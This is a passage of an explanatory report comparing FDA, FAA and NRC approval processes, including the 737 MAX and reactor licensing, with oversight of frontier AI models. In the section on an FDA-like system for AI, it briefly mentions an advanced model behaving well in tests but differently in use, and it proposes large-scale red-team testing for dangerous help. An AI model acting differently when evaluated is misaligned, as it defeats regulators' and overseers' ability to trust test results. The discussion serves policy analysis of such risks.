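A newer procedure covers software that its maker expects to keep improving, such as a program that looks for signs of disease in medical scans. In December 2022, Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to authorise a **predetermined change control plan** together with a medical device. The plan describes the maker's future changes, and once the FDA has authorised it, the maker may release any update that follows it without a new application.

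In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks for three things in such a plan. The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make. It describes how it will make and check each one, including the data, how it will retrain the model, the tests the new version must pass and how it will inform users. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination.

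Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might let the maker retrain it on images from new types of scanner, as long as it still catches 95% of the strokes in a reserved set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. If a retrained version catches only 93%, the maker can't release it under the plan. To make the program detect tumours as well, the maker must submit a new application, however well the new version performs.

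The device's intended use, the tests and the pass mark therefore stay fixed, while the model itself may change. With flu vaccines, the FDA relies mainly on an unchanged production process. With retrained models, it relies on the tests, because the same training procedure can produce a model that behaves differently when given new data.

The procedure also has a safeguard against a long series of small changes. Many US devices reach the market because their makers show that the device is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the maker of the new device must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not a later update. Within one device's plan, though, the risk that a bad update passes its tests still grows with the number of updates, and a maker that reuses the same test scans may gradually fit its model to them.

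### Reviews in one to two months

The FDA has also tried to speed up the review itself. In June 2025 it announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher programme, which offered decisions within one to two months for products that served national priorities, such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, voucher products must meet the same safety and effectiveness standards as other products. The time savings come from submitting parts of the application early, more contact with FDA staff, and a panel at which reviewers and senior officials discuss the product. When it announced the first vouchers, the FDA reserved the right to take longer if an application was incomplete or its scientists saw another reason to do so.

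By November 2026, the agency had awarded vouchers to 22 drugs and approved 12 of them, according to a Reuters report cited in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). Several approvals came at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. Eight months is a large cut in review time but only about 7% of a ten-year development programme.

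The 12 approvals are also less impressive than they sound. The first was for US production of an antibiotic and the fourth was for a higher dose of semaglutide, an existing weight-loss drug. The fifth, on 1 April 2026, was the first for a completely new molecule. Reviewers can probably assess a new dose or factory faster than a new molecule, since they can reuse much of the earlier evidence. According to McGovern, the special panel never reviewed the two most recent drugs, and one of them took about as long as breakthrough cancer drugs usually do.

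Peter Stein, who used to head the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, published a letter that it had submitted for the FDA's June hearing (CSPI, 2026). The signatories argued that such short reviews endanger consumers and that the choice of products had become political. Some also suspected the programme of favouring companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as those for lower prices.

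The programme may already be over. Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that the FDA had shelved it, but the health department insists it is continuing. The agency has awarded no vouchers since its commissioner, Marty Makary, left in May. It is too early to tell whether the faster reviews missed anything. The first approval came in December 2025, and if later problems take as long to appear as they did in Downing's study, half of them won't surface until 2030 or later.

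### Could an FDA for frontier AI work?

At a congressional hearing in 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an FDA-like system for AI. Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, examined what that would require. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take a further step, such as selling it. The threat of refusal gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would. A rule that only requires AI companies to report their test results, like the US executive order of 2023, lacks that threat.

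They argue that this works for drugs because drugs meet several conditions that frontier AI meets poorly. One condition is that the regulator knows what the product is. A drug is a particular molecule, so reports from thousands of patients can go into one dataset. But developers and customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and either step can change its risks. It is unclear when a modified model needs new approval and how much of the old evidence still applies.

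The regulator also has to know what to look for. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can estimate how often it occurs. Many of the harms people fear from AI have never happened, and testers tend to check for the ones they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. An advanced model might also behave well in tests but differently in use.

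Finally, the regulator needs to see what companies are doing and be able to stop them. Approval at the point of sale might come too late for AI, because thieves could copy and use an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone. Carpenter and Ezell consider the two greatest obstacles to be enforcement and the lack of well-defined risks that testers can measure in large samples.

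Frequent releases make all this harder. A company that had a new model ready every 56 days would finish five more during a standard ten-month drug review and three during a six-month one. Only the disputed voucher timeline is close to that interval. But this comparison assumes today's pace, which a regulator with a veto would change. Companies would probably submit fewer, larger updates, and users would wait longer for improvements, including safety improvements.

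Carpenter and Ezell themselves give much of the best reply. The conditions that make drug approval work didn't exist when drug regulation began. The US drug law of 1906 let the government remove products from the market but not block new drugs beforehand. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became mandatory in 1962, as statistics and trial methods improved. AI regulators could likewise start with lighter rules and learn as they go. They might also be able to detect the largest training runs, because these need enormous amounts of computing power. Strict rules don't always drive countries to undercut each other. European drug regulators, for example, gradually moved towards the stricter American approach.

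*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* proposes narrowing the permitted uses of AI models and then testing each use on the scale of a clinical trial. Drugs are already restricted this way, in that many might help with several diseases but a company can market one only for the uses it has tested. If 3,000 independent teams all failed to get dangerous help from a model, the rule of three would put the upper limit on such teams' success rate at about 1 in 1,000. A test of this size is feasible with amateurs, since players of Gandalf, an online game in which people try to trick an AI system, have already logged over a million sessions. The same test would cost about $3 billion if each team spent $1 million.

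The proposal is persuasive for narrow products, and change control plans show that regulators can let such products change quickly. It is much weaker for general-purpose models, which people value for their many uses, because no maker can list all of those uses in advance. Attackers also differ from patients in a trial, because once one finds a method that works, thousands of others can copy it. Each new version would also need another 3,000 attempts unless there were some equivalent of a change control plan.

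The FDA learned from experience, acquiring its powers over decades and partly in response to drug disasters, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that the worst AI accidents might be hard to recover from.

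## Airliners: certification, derivative designs and the 737 MAX

Airliner designs, unlike most medicines, are revised repeatedly over several decades, so aviation regulators have had to decide which evidence about an old version still applies to a new one.

### How the FAA approves a new design

In the United States, a manufacturer needs a type certificate from the FAA before airlines can carry passengers in a new design. FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases:

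1. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the aircraft and applies for certification.
2. The FAA sets the certification basis, which is the list of rules the design must meet. If a feature is so new that no rule covers it, the agency writes special conditions.
3. The manufacturer drafts certification plans. For each rule, they specify the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will show compliance.
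4. The FAA audits the factory and its quality system.
5. The manufacturer tests the aircraft on the ground and in the air. FAA inspectors check that the prototypes match the design, and the agency oversees the official flight tests.
6. The FAA verifies that the design meets every requirement and issues the type certificate.
7. The FAA issues a production certificate, which allows mass production.

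The FAA says certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years. A derivative of an approved aircraft needs only an amended type certificate, which typically takes three to five years. Ronnie Gipson, a law professor at Penn State, told Quartz that amended certification is faster because the FAA is "no longer looking at the aircraft from nose to tail".

Even nine years of testing couldn't directly show that an airliner is as safe as passengers expect. About one airliner flight in every 2.5 to 3 million worldwide ended in a fatal crash in the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need about 7.5 million flights without a fatal crash to demonstrate a rate that low. Certification therefore depends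 heavily on analysis, in which engineers estimate how often each part will fail, what the failure will do to the aircraft and how the pilots will respond. If one of those estimates is wrong, a short test programme may well not reveal it.

### What a derivative has to prove

eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires a manufacturer to apply for a new certificate if it changes an approved aircraft so extensively that the FAA would have to investigate compliance with substantially all the applicable rules again. For smaller changes, the manufacturer can call the result a derivative and amend the old certificate, and a regulation called the changed product rule determines which edition of the safety rules applies.

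The edition matters because the FAA keeps tightening its rules. Before 2000, a manufacturer could substantially alter an old design through a series of changes that each looked small. FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the agency introduced the modern rule because such changes had added up to significant differences from the original product.

The current text is in eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*. By default, the change and every area it affects must meet the rules in force on the day the manufacturer applies. The manufacturer may use older rules in three cases:

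- The FAA finds that the change as a whole is not significant.
- The FAA finds that the change doesn't affect a particular area or system.
- The change does affect it, but the newer rule would add little to safety or would be impractical.

The FAA has to consider a change together with all relevant earlier changes when deciding whether it is significant. This is meant to stop a manufacturer from splitting a large redesign into small ones. A change is automatically significant if it doesn't keep both the aircraft's general configuration and its principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. An application to change an airliner expires after five years. If the project takes longer, the manufacturer has to move to a later application date and may have to meet newer rules.

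A manufacturer that fits larger engines to an existing airliner has to show that the engines and everything they affect, such as the wing and the flight controls, meet today's rules. It doesn't have to retest parts the change doesn't affect, such as the passenger doors. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) made this limit explicit by replacing wording that seemed to require the whole changed aircraft to comply.

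This approach avoids much repeated work, but the manufacturer has to know what a change affects before it has been assessed. That is easy when the change is to a door, but much harder when it is to software that reads several sensors and moves the tail.

### Four generations of the 737, and the 777X

The first three dates below come from the FAA's data sheet for the 737, and the last is the date the FAA approved the first MAX.

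| 737 generation | First model approved | FAA approval | Years since previous generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 737-100 | 15 December 1967 | – |
| Classic | 737-300 | 14 November 1984 | 16.9 |
| Next Generation | 737-700 | 7 November 1997 | 13.0 |
| MAX | 737-8 | 8 March 2017 | 19.3 |

The generations came 16 years apart on average. Boeing also approved longer and shorter versions for sale within each generation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) counts the MAX as the twelfth derivative of the original, or about one derivative every four years. That interval is fairer to compare with OpenAI's 56 days than the 16-year gap is, because most of OpenAI's releases are also derivatives.

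Unlike an outside tester of AI models, the FAA can't fall behind the releases, because each aircraft has to wait for its approval.

Boeing announced the 777X, a larger version of the 777 with new engines, in 2013, according to Wicho (2026). That Spanish blog post, *Emirates dice que no está dispuesta a aceptar ninguno de los primeros*, put the plane's likely entry into service in mid-2027, seven years later than first planned. The first model, the 777-9, first flew in 2020. In September, Dexter (2026) reported in *Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году* that testing would run into 2027 because of problems certifying its engines. *Emirates erwartet erste 777X erst Ende 2027 und entscheidet bald über 787* reports that the airline Emirates now expects its first 777X at the end of 2027, and Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* describes certification as heading for another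 delay. If Emirates is right, this derivative will have taken 14 years from announcement to delivery, longer than a typical new medicine spends in clinical development.

Smaller changes can be slow as well. Boeing launched the 737 MAX 10, the longest version of the MAX, in 2017. In September 2026 it was still uncertified, though Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, expected approval "very soon" (Vasile, 2026, *737 MAX 10 Certification Coming ‘Very Soon,’ Boeing CEO Says*).

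### How Boeing came to build the MAX

In December 2010, Boeing's rival Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were meant to use up to 15% less fuel. Boeing was considering replacing the 737 with a completely new aircraft. In January 2011, the head of its airliner division told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737.

American Airlines changed that within months. It had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but in the spring it told Boeing that it was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In August, Boeing launched the 737 MAX with commitments for 496 aircraft. The House committee, whose Democratic staff investigated the MAX for 18 months, cites an analyst's estimate that new engines would cost about $3 billion to develop and a new aircraft about $10 billion. Boeing also wanted to let airlines move their 737 pilots to the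 MAX without simulator training, so it had a strong reason to keep the cockpit and handling familiar.

The 737 sits low, so the larger engines wouldn't fit under the wing in the old position. Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In some conditions this made the nose more likely to pitch up, which can lead to a stall, where the wings lose lift. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (**MCAS**). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down, without any command from the pilots.

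### What Boeing and the FAA assumed about MCAS

In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX was a significant change from its predecessor, so the newest rules applied by default. Boeing's list of differences had 201 entries and mentioned MCAS only briefly, as one of several software changes to the flight controls.

Boeing first designed the MCAS software for rare, high-speed turns. During development, Boeing extended it to low-speed flight and let it move the tail by up to about 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing hadn't consistently updated the safety assessments after these changes or adequately checked the assumptions behind them. Boeing also reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft without adequately studying whether they still applied.

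In its hazard assessment, Boeing assumed that a pilot who felt strong forces on the controls would immediately act to relieve them. FAA guidance allowed this assumption, and Boeing had used it for other models. But a faulty sensor could also set off several alarms at once, and Boeing didn't properly consider how a startled crew would cope with the alarms and the control forces together.

MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and it could activate repeatedly if that sensor kept giving a false reading. FAA (2021) lists these as the first two safety issues in its review of the MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found emails in which Boeing employees had raised concerns about the single sensor in 2015 and about repeated activation in 2016.

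The pilots had little chance to learn about this because Boeing had removed the description of MCAS from the draft of their operating manual. As a result, the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed didn't fully know about the software either. The FAA had also delegated a high proportion of the compliance checks to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Such delegation is common around the world, but the review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing had assessed it properly.

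Boeing also used the changed product rule's exception for impractical requirements. Newer rules required a modern alerting system that helps pilots decide which fault to deal with first when several alarms go off together. In a 2012 presentation, Boeing staff warned that full compliance would bring considerable cost and schedule risk and more pilot training. They planned to argue that the cost was out of proportion to the safety benefit. The FAA accepted the argument, and the MAX kept the older style of alerts.

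### Two crashes, and an estimate of fifteen more

The FAA approved the first MAX on 8 March 2017, about five years after Boeing applied. That is the top of the usual range for a derivative and the bottom of the range for a new aircraft. Airlines began flying it in May.

On 29 October 2018, a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for handling such a fault to the flight manual, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix.

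In early December, FAA staff estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. They assumed a fleet of thousands of aircraft over about 45 years, which works out at an average of one crash every three years. At that rate, the chance of another crash within three months would have been about 8%, but the estimate implied a lower chance at the time because airlines had received only a few hundred of the aircraft. The calculation also assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would handle the fault correctly, so the agency was again relying on pilots, weeks after a crew had been unable to save their aircraft.

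On 9 January 2019, the FAA began its first detailed in-house analysis of how MCAS worked. A draft dated 8 February found that the MAX complied with the regulations but raised doubts about some of the assumptions. On 10 March, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off in very similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board. An FAA employee printed the draft the next day, and the agency never completed it.

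One more crash makes it very likely, though not certain, that the estimate was too low. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after several other countries had acted. It allowed flights again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once for each event. Pilots also had to train in a simulator.

The detection lag, counted from the first passenger flight to the first crash, was 17 months. In that time, the FAA approved another version with MCAS, the 737-9, even though new versions of the 737 arrive slowly. At its median interval between models, OpenAI would have released nine more.

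### What the MAX teaches about reusing evidence

The MAX does not show that derivatives are less safe than new designs. A derivative keeps many parts that have worked reliably over millions of flights. Regulators grounded the Boeing 787, a new design, in January 2013 after two battery incidents. According to the House committee, US investigators later found flawed safety assumptions and inadequate FAA oversight in that case too.

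The FAA's label for the 737 MAX's design changes doesn't explain the crashes either. The legally relevant finding, made in 2012, was that the change was significant, and it didn't prevent them. After the crashes, the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* described the MAX as having "minor changes" from its predecessor. By July 2025, the agency had replaced this with "major changes" in the same passage.

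The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA had followed the changed product rule, and that the rule worked for separate, self-contained changes but poorly for cumulative effects and for interactions between systems or between the aircraft and its crew. A small change can invalidate earlier evidence about a hazard by breaking an assumption about how the product behaves or how people use it. A developer who reuses evidence should therefore list the assumptions behind it and check each one against the change, including any change made after the assessment began. The same care seems sensible where the EU makes a concession for AI models similar to earlier ones.

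This check wouldn't have been enough by itself for the MAX, because someone also needs the authority to act on what it finds. Boeing employees had noticed some of the weak points, but the company either dismissed their concerns or didn't address them adequately.

### The 2020 reform

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It strengthened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' employees who work on the agency's behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. It also barred the FAA, after December 2022, from approving airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. Congress later exempted the MAX 7 and MAX 10 from this rule, provided that Boeing added other safety features.

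The Act also told the FAA to re-examine the changed product rule, but progress has been slow. In 2024 Congress ordered the agency to propose a revised rule within 18 months, according to EPA's *US Changed Product Rule* (2024). That year the FAA set up the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee to advise it. In July 2026 the committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) was still recommending definitions of terms such as "significant change" and "impractical", along with a process for notifying the public about exceptions for impracticality and letting people comment on them. In August 2026 the exception that Boeing had used for the MAX's alerts was still in the regulation.

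The FAA has also been under pressure to move faster. Quartz reported in 2025 that the agency planned to propose changes to make certification quicker and cheaper while maintaining or improving safety. Gipson warned that some regulations exist because of past accidents and should stay.

### Flying far from an airport on two engines

Some aviation rules require experience in service rather than tests or analysis. The best example concerns twin-engine airliners. If one engine stops over the ocean, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the other engine, which has more time to fail if the airport is farther away.

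From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, measured at the speed the aircraft could fly on one engine. That ruled out the most direct routes across much of the Atlantic and Pacific. Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines of the 1950s, and in 1985 the FAA began to allow flights up to 120 minutes from an airport. It raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988. These permissions are known as **ETOPS**, originally short for extended-range twin-engine operational performance standards.

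At first, the permission depended on an aircraft's record in service. The FAA normally wanted the worldwide fleet with a given combination of aircraft and engine to have logged at least 250,000 engine-hours, which is roughly what 34 twin-engine aircraft accumulate in a year if each flies ten hours a day. The rate of engine shutdowns in flight had to be no higher than about 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, and 0.02 for flights up to 180 minutes. An airline also normally needed a year's experience with the aircraft before it could fly to the 120-minute limit, and another year at that limit before it could go to 180.

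If the engines fail independently, the stricter rate makes losing both very unlikely. On a ten-hour flight with two engines, the chance that one shuts down is 2 × 10 × 0.00002, or 1 in 2,500. The chance that the other then shuts down during a three-hour diversion is 3 × 0.00002, or about 1 in 17,000. Multiplied together, these give a chance of losing both engines of about 1 in 42 million flights.

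### How the Boeing 777 got permission on its first day

Boeing designed the 777 for long routes, and its first customer, United Airlines, wanted to fly it across the Atlantic at once. Waiting two years to build up service experience would have removed much of the reason for buying it, so Boeing and the FAA agreed on a programme, called early ETOPS, to replace that experience.

Engineers went through the causes of engine shutdowns and diversions on earlier airliners and had to show how the 777's design dealt with each one. The engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, ran an engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground, with its rotating parts deliberately unbalanced to increase vibration. Boeing flew a test aircraft 1,000 times in conditions meant to resemble airline service, with airline-style maintenance and some diversions on one engine. It also had to record and resolve every relevant problem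 before approval.

The FAA granted permission for 180 minutes on 30 May 1995, and United carried its first passengers on 7 June.

The tests could not have shown statistically that the engines met the required shutdown rate. By the rule of three, showing this would take 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown. If the 1,000 test flights had lasted three hours each, the two engines would have run a total of 6,000 hours. Even with no shutdowns, the upper limit on the shutdown rate would be 0.5 per 1,000 hours, 25 times the required rate.

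The case for approval therefore depended on engineers' decades of records of why jet engines fail. Much of the damage comes from wear, which builds up with each take-off and landing. A long-haul aircraft that makes two flights a day takes about four years to reach 3,000 flights, so the ground test compressed several years of wear into a few months. The tested engine was also the same design as the one on sale, and the FAA could watch the early flights closely and withdraw its permission if the shutdown rate proved too high. AI developers can also run years' worth of use in a short time, but they have no comparable record of why their models fail.

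The 777's later record largely supports the decision. Its first fatal accident came 18 years after it entered service, when an Asiana Airlines crew approached San Francisco too slowly in 2013. Engine reliability was not a factor. But British Airways, whose first 777s had a different engine, made by General Electric, temporarily took them off transatlantic routes in 1997 because of wear in the engines' gearbox bearings.

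In 2007 the FAA wrote both routes into its permanent regulations, so a manufacturer can now qualify through a service record, an early ETOPS programme or a combination of the two. Some 777s have since been approved to fly up to 330 minutes from an airport. The 777-9 has not yet completed its own programme. According to Aviation Week's *Ortberg Says ETOPS Testing Will Not Delay 777-9 Delivery Timing*, the date of its ETOPS tests was still unknown.

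The most serious challenge to the reasoning behind ETOPS came in January 2008, more than 12 years after the 777 entered service. Both Rolls-Royce engines of a British Airways 777 lost power at almost the same time on approach to London Heathrow, and the aircraft landed short of the runway. Everyone survived. Investigators concluded that ice had formed in the fuel system during the flight from Beijing and then restricted the flow to both engines. The certification requirements didn't cover this risk because nobody had recognised it. Because the two failures had the same cause, multiplying their separate probabilities would have greatly underestimated the chance of both engines losing power.

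## Power reactors: designs that outlast the people who approved them

Nuclear regulators can't easily wait for a service record the way the FAA did when it asked for 250,000 engine-hours before letting twin-engine airliners fly far out over the ocean. A single reactor running without a break would take more than 28 years to log that many hours.

Reactors also stay in use for decades. In the United States, the first operating licence lasts 40 years, and owners can renew it for 20 years at a time. Nine Mile Point 1, in New York State, began commercial operation in 1969 and was still running in 2026. Congress replaced the agency that licensed it, the Atomic Energy Commission, in the 1970s, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the supervision of reactors.

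New reactor designs reach the market slowly, but regulators account for only part of the delay. Comparisons between reactors and AI models often combine review, redesign and construction into a single figure of about 20 years.

### The AP1000: 21 years from application to power

The AP1000 is a large reactor from the US company Westinghouse. If an accident cuts off its power supply, it relies on gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps to cool the fuel. On 28 March 2002, Westinghouse applied to have the design certified, according to NRC (2012). Certification settles the safety of a standard design in advance, so a power company that wants to build the reactor doesn't have to prove the design safe again, though it still needs a licence for its own site.

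The first AP1000s in the United States are units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle power station in Georgia. The table follows unit 3. The review dates come from NRC notices, including NRC (2006), and the licence date comes from the *Opening Brief for Petitioners* (2012), which opponents of the project filed in court.

| Stage | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical review of the original design | March 2002 | September 2004 | 2.5 |
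| Rulemaking to certify it | September 2004 | January 2006 | 1.4 |
| Preparation of an amended design | January 2006 | May 2007 | 1.3 |
| Review and further redesign | May 2007 | December 2011 | 4.6 |
| Remaining steps to the Vogtle licence | December 2011 | February 2012 | 0.1 |
| Construction and testing | February 2012 | July 2023 | 11.5 |

Construction and testing took slightly more than half of the 21 years. Unit 4 began commercial operation in April 2024, nine months after unit 3.

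The original certification took less than four years, and the amendment took longer. NRC (2011) gives several reasons for the amendment. Westinghouse had to account for the possible impact of a large airliner, a concern that had grown after the attacks of September 2001. It also improved the design and filled in details that the first certification had left open. For some of those details, the NRC had originally approved only the criteria that the finished design would have to meet.

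It is hard to say how much of the 4.6 years was due to the regulator and how much to the company. In October 2009, NRC staff told Westinghouse it hadn't shown that its redesigned shield building, the thick outer structure around the reactor, was strong enough. Westinghouse then revised the design. A faster regulator would have raised that objection sooner, but the company would still have had to fix the design.

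Vogtle's owners saved some time by applying for their licence in 2008, while the NRC was still reviewing the amendment. They also arranged finance during the review, so financing didn't add a separate stage. But Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017, and the cost of the two units rose from about $14 billion to more than $30 billion.

The owners had expected unit 3 to start in 2016, but parts of the detailed design were unfinished when work began, and suppliers struggled to make the large prefabricated sections. Regulation also caused some of the delay during construction. In 2012, NRC inspectors found that steel bars in the foundation didn't match the approved design, and the owners needed a licence change before they could pour the concrete in March 2013.

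### NuScale: certified just as its successor arrived

NuScale Power, a US company, designed a much smaller reactor that a factory could build as a module. A plant would have had up to twelve modules of 50 megawatts each. NuScale applied for certification in a letter dated 31 December 2016, according to the NRC.

The NRC finished its technical review in August 2020, after 3.7 years. Its commissioners voted to certify the design in July 2022, as World Nuclear News' *US regulator completes first SMR design certification rulemaking* reports. The final rule came out in January 2023, so rulemaking took another 2.4 years after the technical review.

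That wait didn't have to delay a customer, because the NRC gave NuScale a standard design approval in September 2020, according to the agency's *Design Certification* page for the reactor. A power company can use such an approval in its licence application, but the approval binds only the NRC's staff and its advisory committee. A certification also settles the matter for the commissioners and at public hearings.

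Meanwhile, NuScale had raised the output of each module to 77 megawatts. It applied for approval of a six-module version in the same month that the NRC published the certification rule for the original, which nobody had built. The assessment of the original had taken about six years, as long as the interval between the two applications, so the assessment ratio was about 1.

For the larger version, NuScale asked only for a standard design approval, which needs no rulemaking. The NRC granted it in May 2025, two months ahead of schedule and 2.4 years after the application. It helped that the staff already knew the original design.

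NuScale's two approvals took 8.4 years in total, and none of that time was spent on construction. The company did most of its redesign while the certification was pending. In November 2023, NuScale and a group of local power companies cancelled the first planned plant, in Idaho, because the expected price of its electricity had risen and too few buyers had signed up.

### How France built reactors in series

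The NRC's latest licensing proposal draws on almost 4,000 years of American reactor operating experience, according to Balch's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026), but that experience is spread over many designs. Dozens of power companies ordered reactors from four main manufacturers, and each company usually hired an engineering firm to design much of the rest of the plant for its site. So two stations with the same type of reactor could have quite different pipes, pumps and control rooms.

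After the oil crisis of 1973, the French government decided to build reactors quickly. Its one state-owned power company, EDF, ordered them in batches from a single manufacturer, Framatome, which started from a Westinghouse design. France built 34 reactors of about 900 megawatts, then 20 of about 1,300 and four of about 1,450. Most reactors within each series were close copies, with some variations.

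Experience with a design builds up much faster when many reactors share it. If a certain part cracked once every 50 years on average in each reactor, with the same risk every year, the owner of a one-off reactor would wait an average of 50 years for the first crack. With 34 identical reactors, EDF would see one after about 18 months and could then inspect the other 33. After a leak at its Bugey 3 reactor in 1991 revealed cracks in the lid of the pressure vessel, EDF similarly checked its other reactors and gradually replaced their lids.

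Operating experience from even a long series of reactors isn't enough to show directly that severe accidents are rare enough. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 reactor-years without a severe accident to show that a design has fewer than one per 1,000 reactor-years. A series of 34 reactors would need 88 years to accumulate that much experience. Nuclear regulators therefore rely heavily on analysis, as aviation regulators do.

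### The same fault in many reactors

In late 2021, EDF found cracks in pipes at Civaux 1, one of the four largest reactors in its standard series. The pipes belonged to the system that injects water to cool the fuel if the main cooling circuit leaks. The cause was stress corrosion, in which mechanical stress and chemical surroundings together make a metal crack. EDF hadn't expected it there because engineers considered that type of steel resistant. The inspection was meant to find damage from repeated temperature changes.

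EDF shut the other three reactors of the series and then found cracks at Penly 1, which belongs to the 1,300-megawatt series. By the spring of 2022, twelve reactors were offline for checks or repairs. French nuclear output fell by 23% that year, to its lowest level since 1988, though maintenance postponed during the pandemic also contributed. France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in about 40 years, just as Europe was running short of Russian gas.

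Civaux 1 first supplied electricity in 1997, about 24 years before the cracks were found. Nobody knows exactly when they began, so there may have been nothing to find for part of that time.

EDF and the French nuclear regulator concluded that the layout of the pipes was a major cause, because it allowed hot and cold water to settle in layers and strain the metal. The 16 reactors most at risk were the 12 later ones in the 1,300-megawatt series and the four largest in the fleet. The 900-megawatt reactors, with a different layout, were much less affected. Standardisation spread the fault, but it also helped EDF decide where to look first. Because EDF had built more than one series, most of its reactors were at lower risk.

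AI models built on the same base model can also share faults, and a company that withdraws them all at once may have no unaffected model to offer instead.

### An 18-month limit

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), to shorten American reactor reviews. It gives the NRC at most 18 months, counted from the first required step in the process, to make a final decision on an application to build and operate a new reactor. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadline by capping those fees. Eighteen months is still much longer than the 30-day review of AI models.

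The order also sets out the supporters' case. Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies went on to complete. Of those it has authorised since, only two have entered commercial operation. The order blames the NRC for guarding against very remote risks without regard for the cost, and for a fee system that rewards slow work. It adds that the energy sources people use when reactors don't get built also carry risks, such as air pollution.

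The point about other energy sources is good, since a delay that prevents no accidents can still cause deaths if coal plants run longer. The count of reactors is weaker evidence. From 2012 to 2018, the NRC licensed 14 large reactors, and companies finished only the two at Vogtle. The owners of two more AP1000s, in South Carolina, abandoned them half-built in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Most of the others never got past planning, largely because natural gas had become cheap and reactors expensive. Slow reviews may have contributed, since gas prices fell while companies were waiting.

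If the limit had held the NRC to 18 months each for the AP1000's original certification and its amendment, unit 3 could have started roughly 5.4 years earlier, cutting the 21 years by about a quarter. This assumes that Westinghouse could have finished its redesign in time.

### What the NRC changed

Trump gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules. In March the NRC said it was on target (Nuclear News, *NRC news*, 2026), but by September its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to continue well into 2027 (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026).

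Some of the rules the NRC did finish save time by changing the order of work. Public hearings on disputed applications used to start only after the staff's technical review, and they often took years. They will now begin as soon as the NRC accepts an objection for hearing, and the agency aims to complete most within about a year and the simplest within six months (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). Holding the hearing during the review need not make either less thorough.

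Another rule lets companies reuse evidence from demonstration reactors run by the Departments of Energy and War. The executive order had directed the NRC to look only at risks that were new in commercial use. The final rule is more careful. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and the NRC still makes its own assessment. Boeing and the FAA needed a similar check for MCAS.

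The NRC has also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts that reviews reactor safety. The committee will concentrate on new designs and important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). This should give its members more time for the hardest questions, though someone must first decide which those are.

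In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, a new licensing route for reactors of any type. Older rules assumed that reactors were cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types had to ask for exemptions. Congress had required the new route in a 2019 law, although NRC (2026) presents it as a rulemaking under the executive order.

### The first decisions

The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors between January and November 2026. Two of them show that the 18-month figure depends heavily on what it covers.

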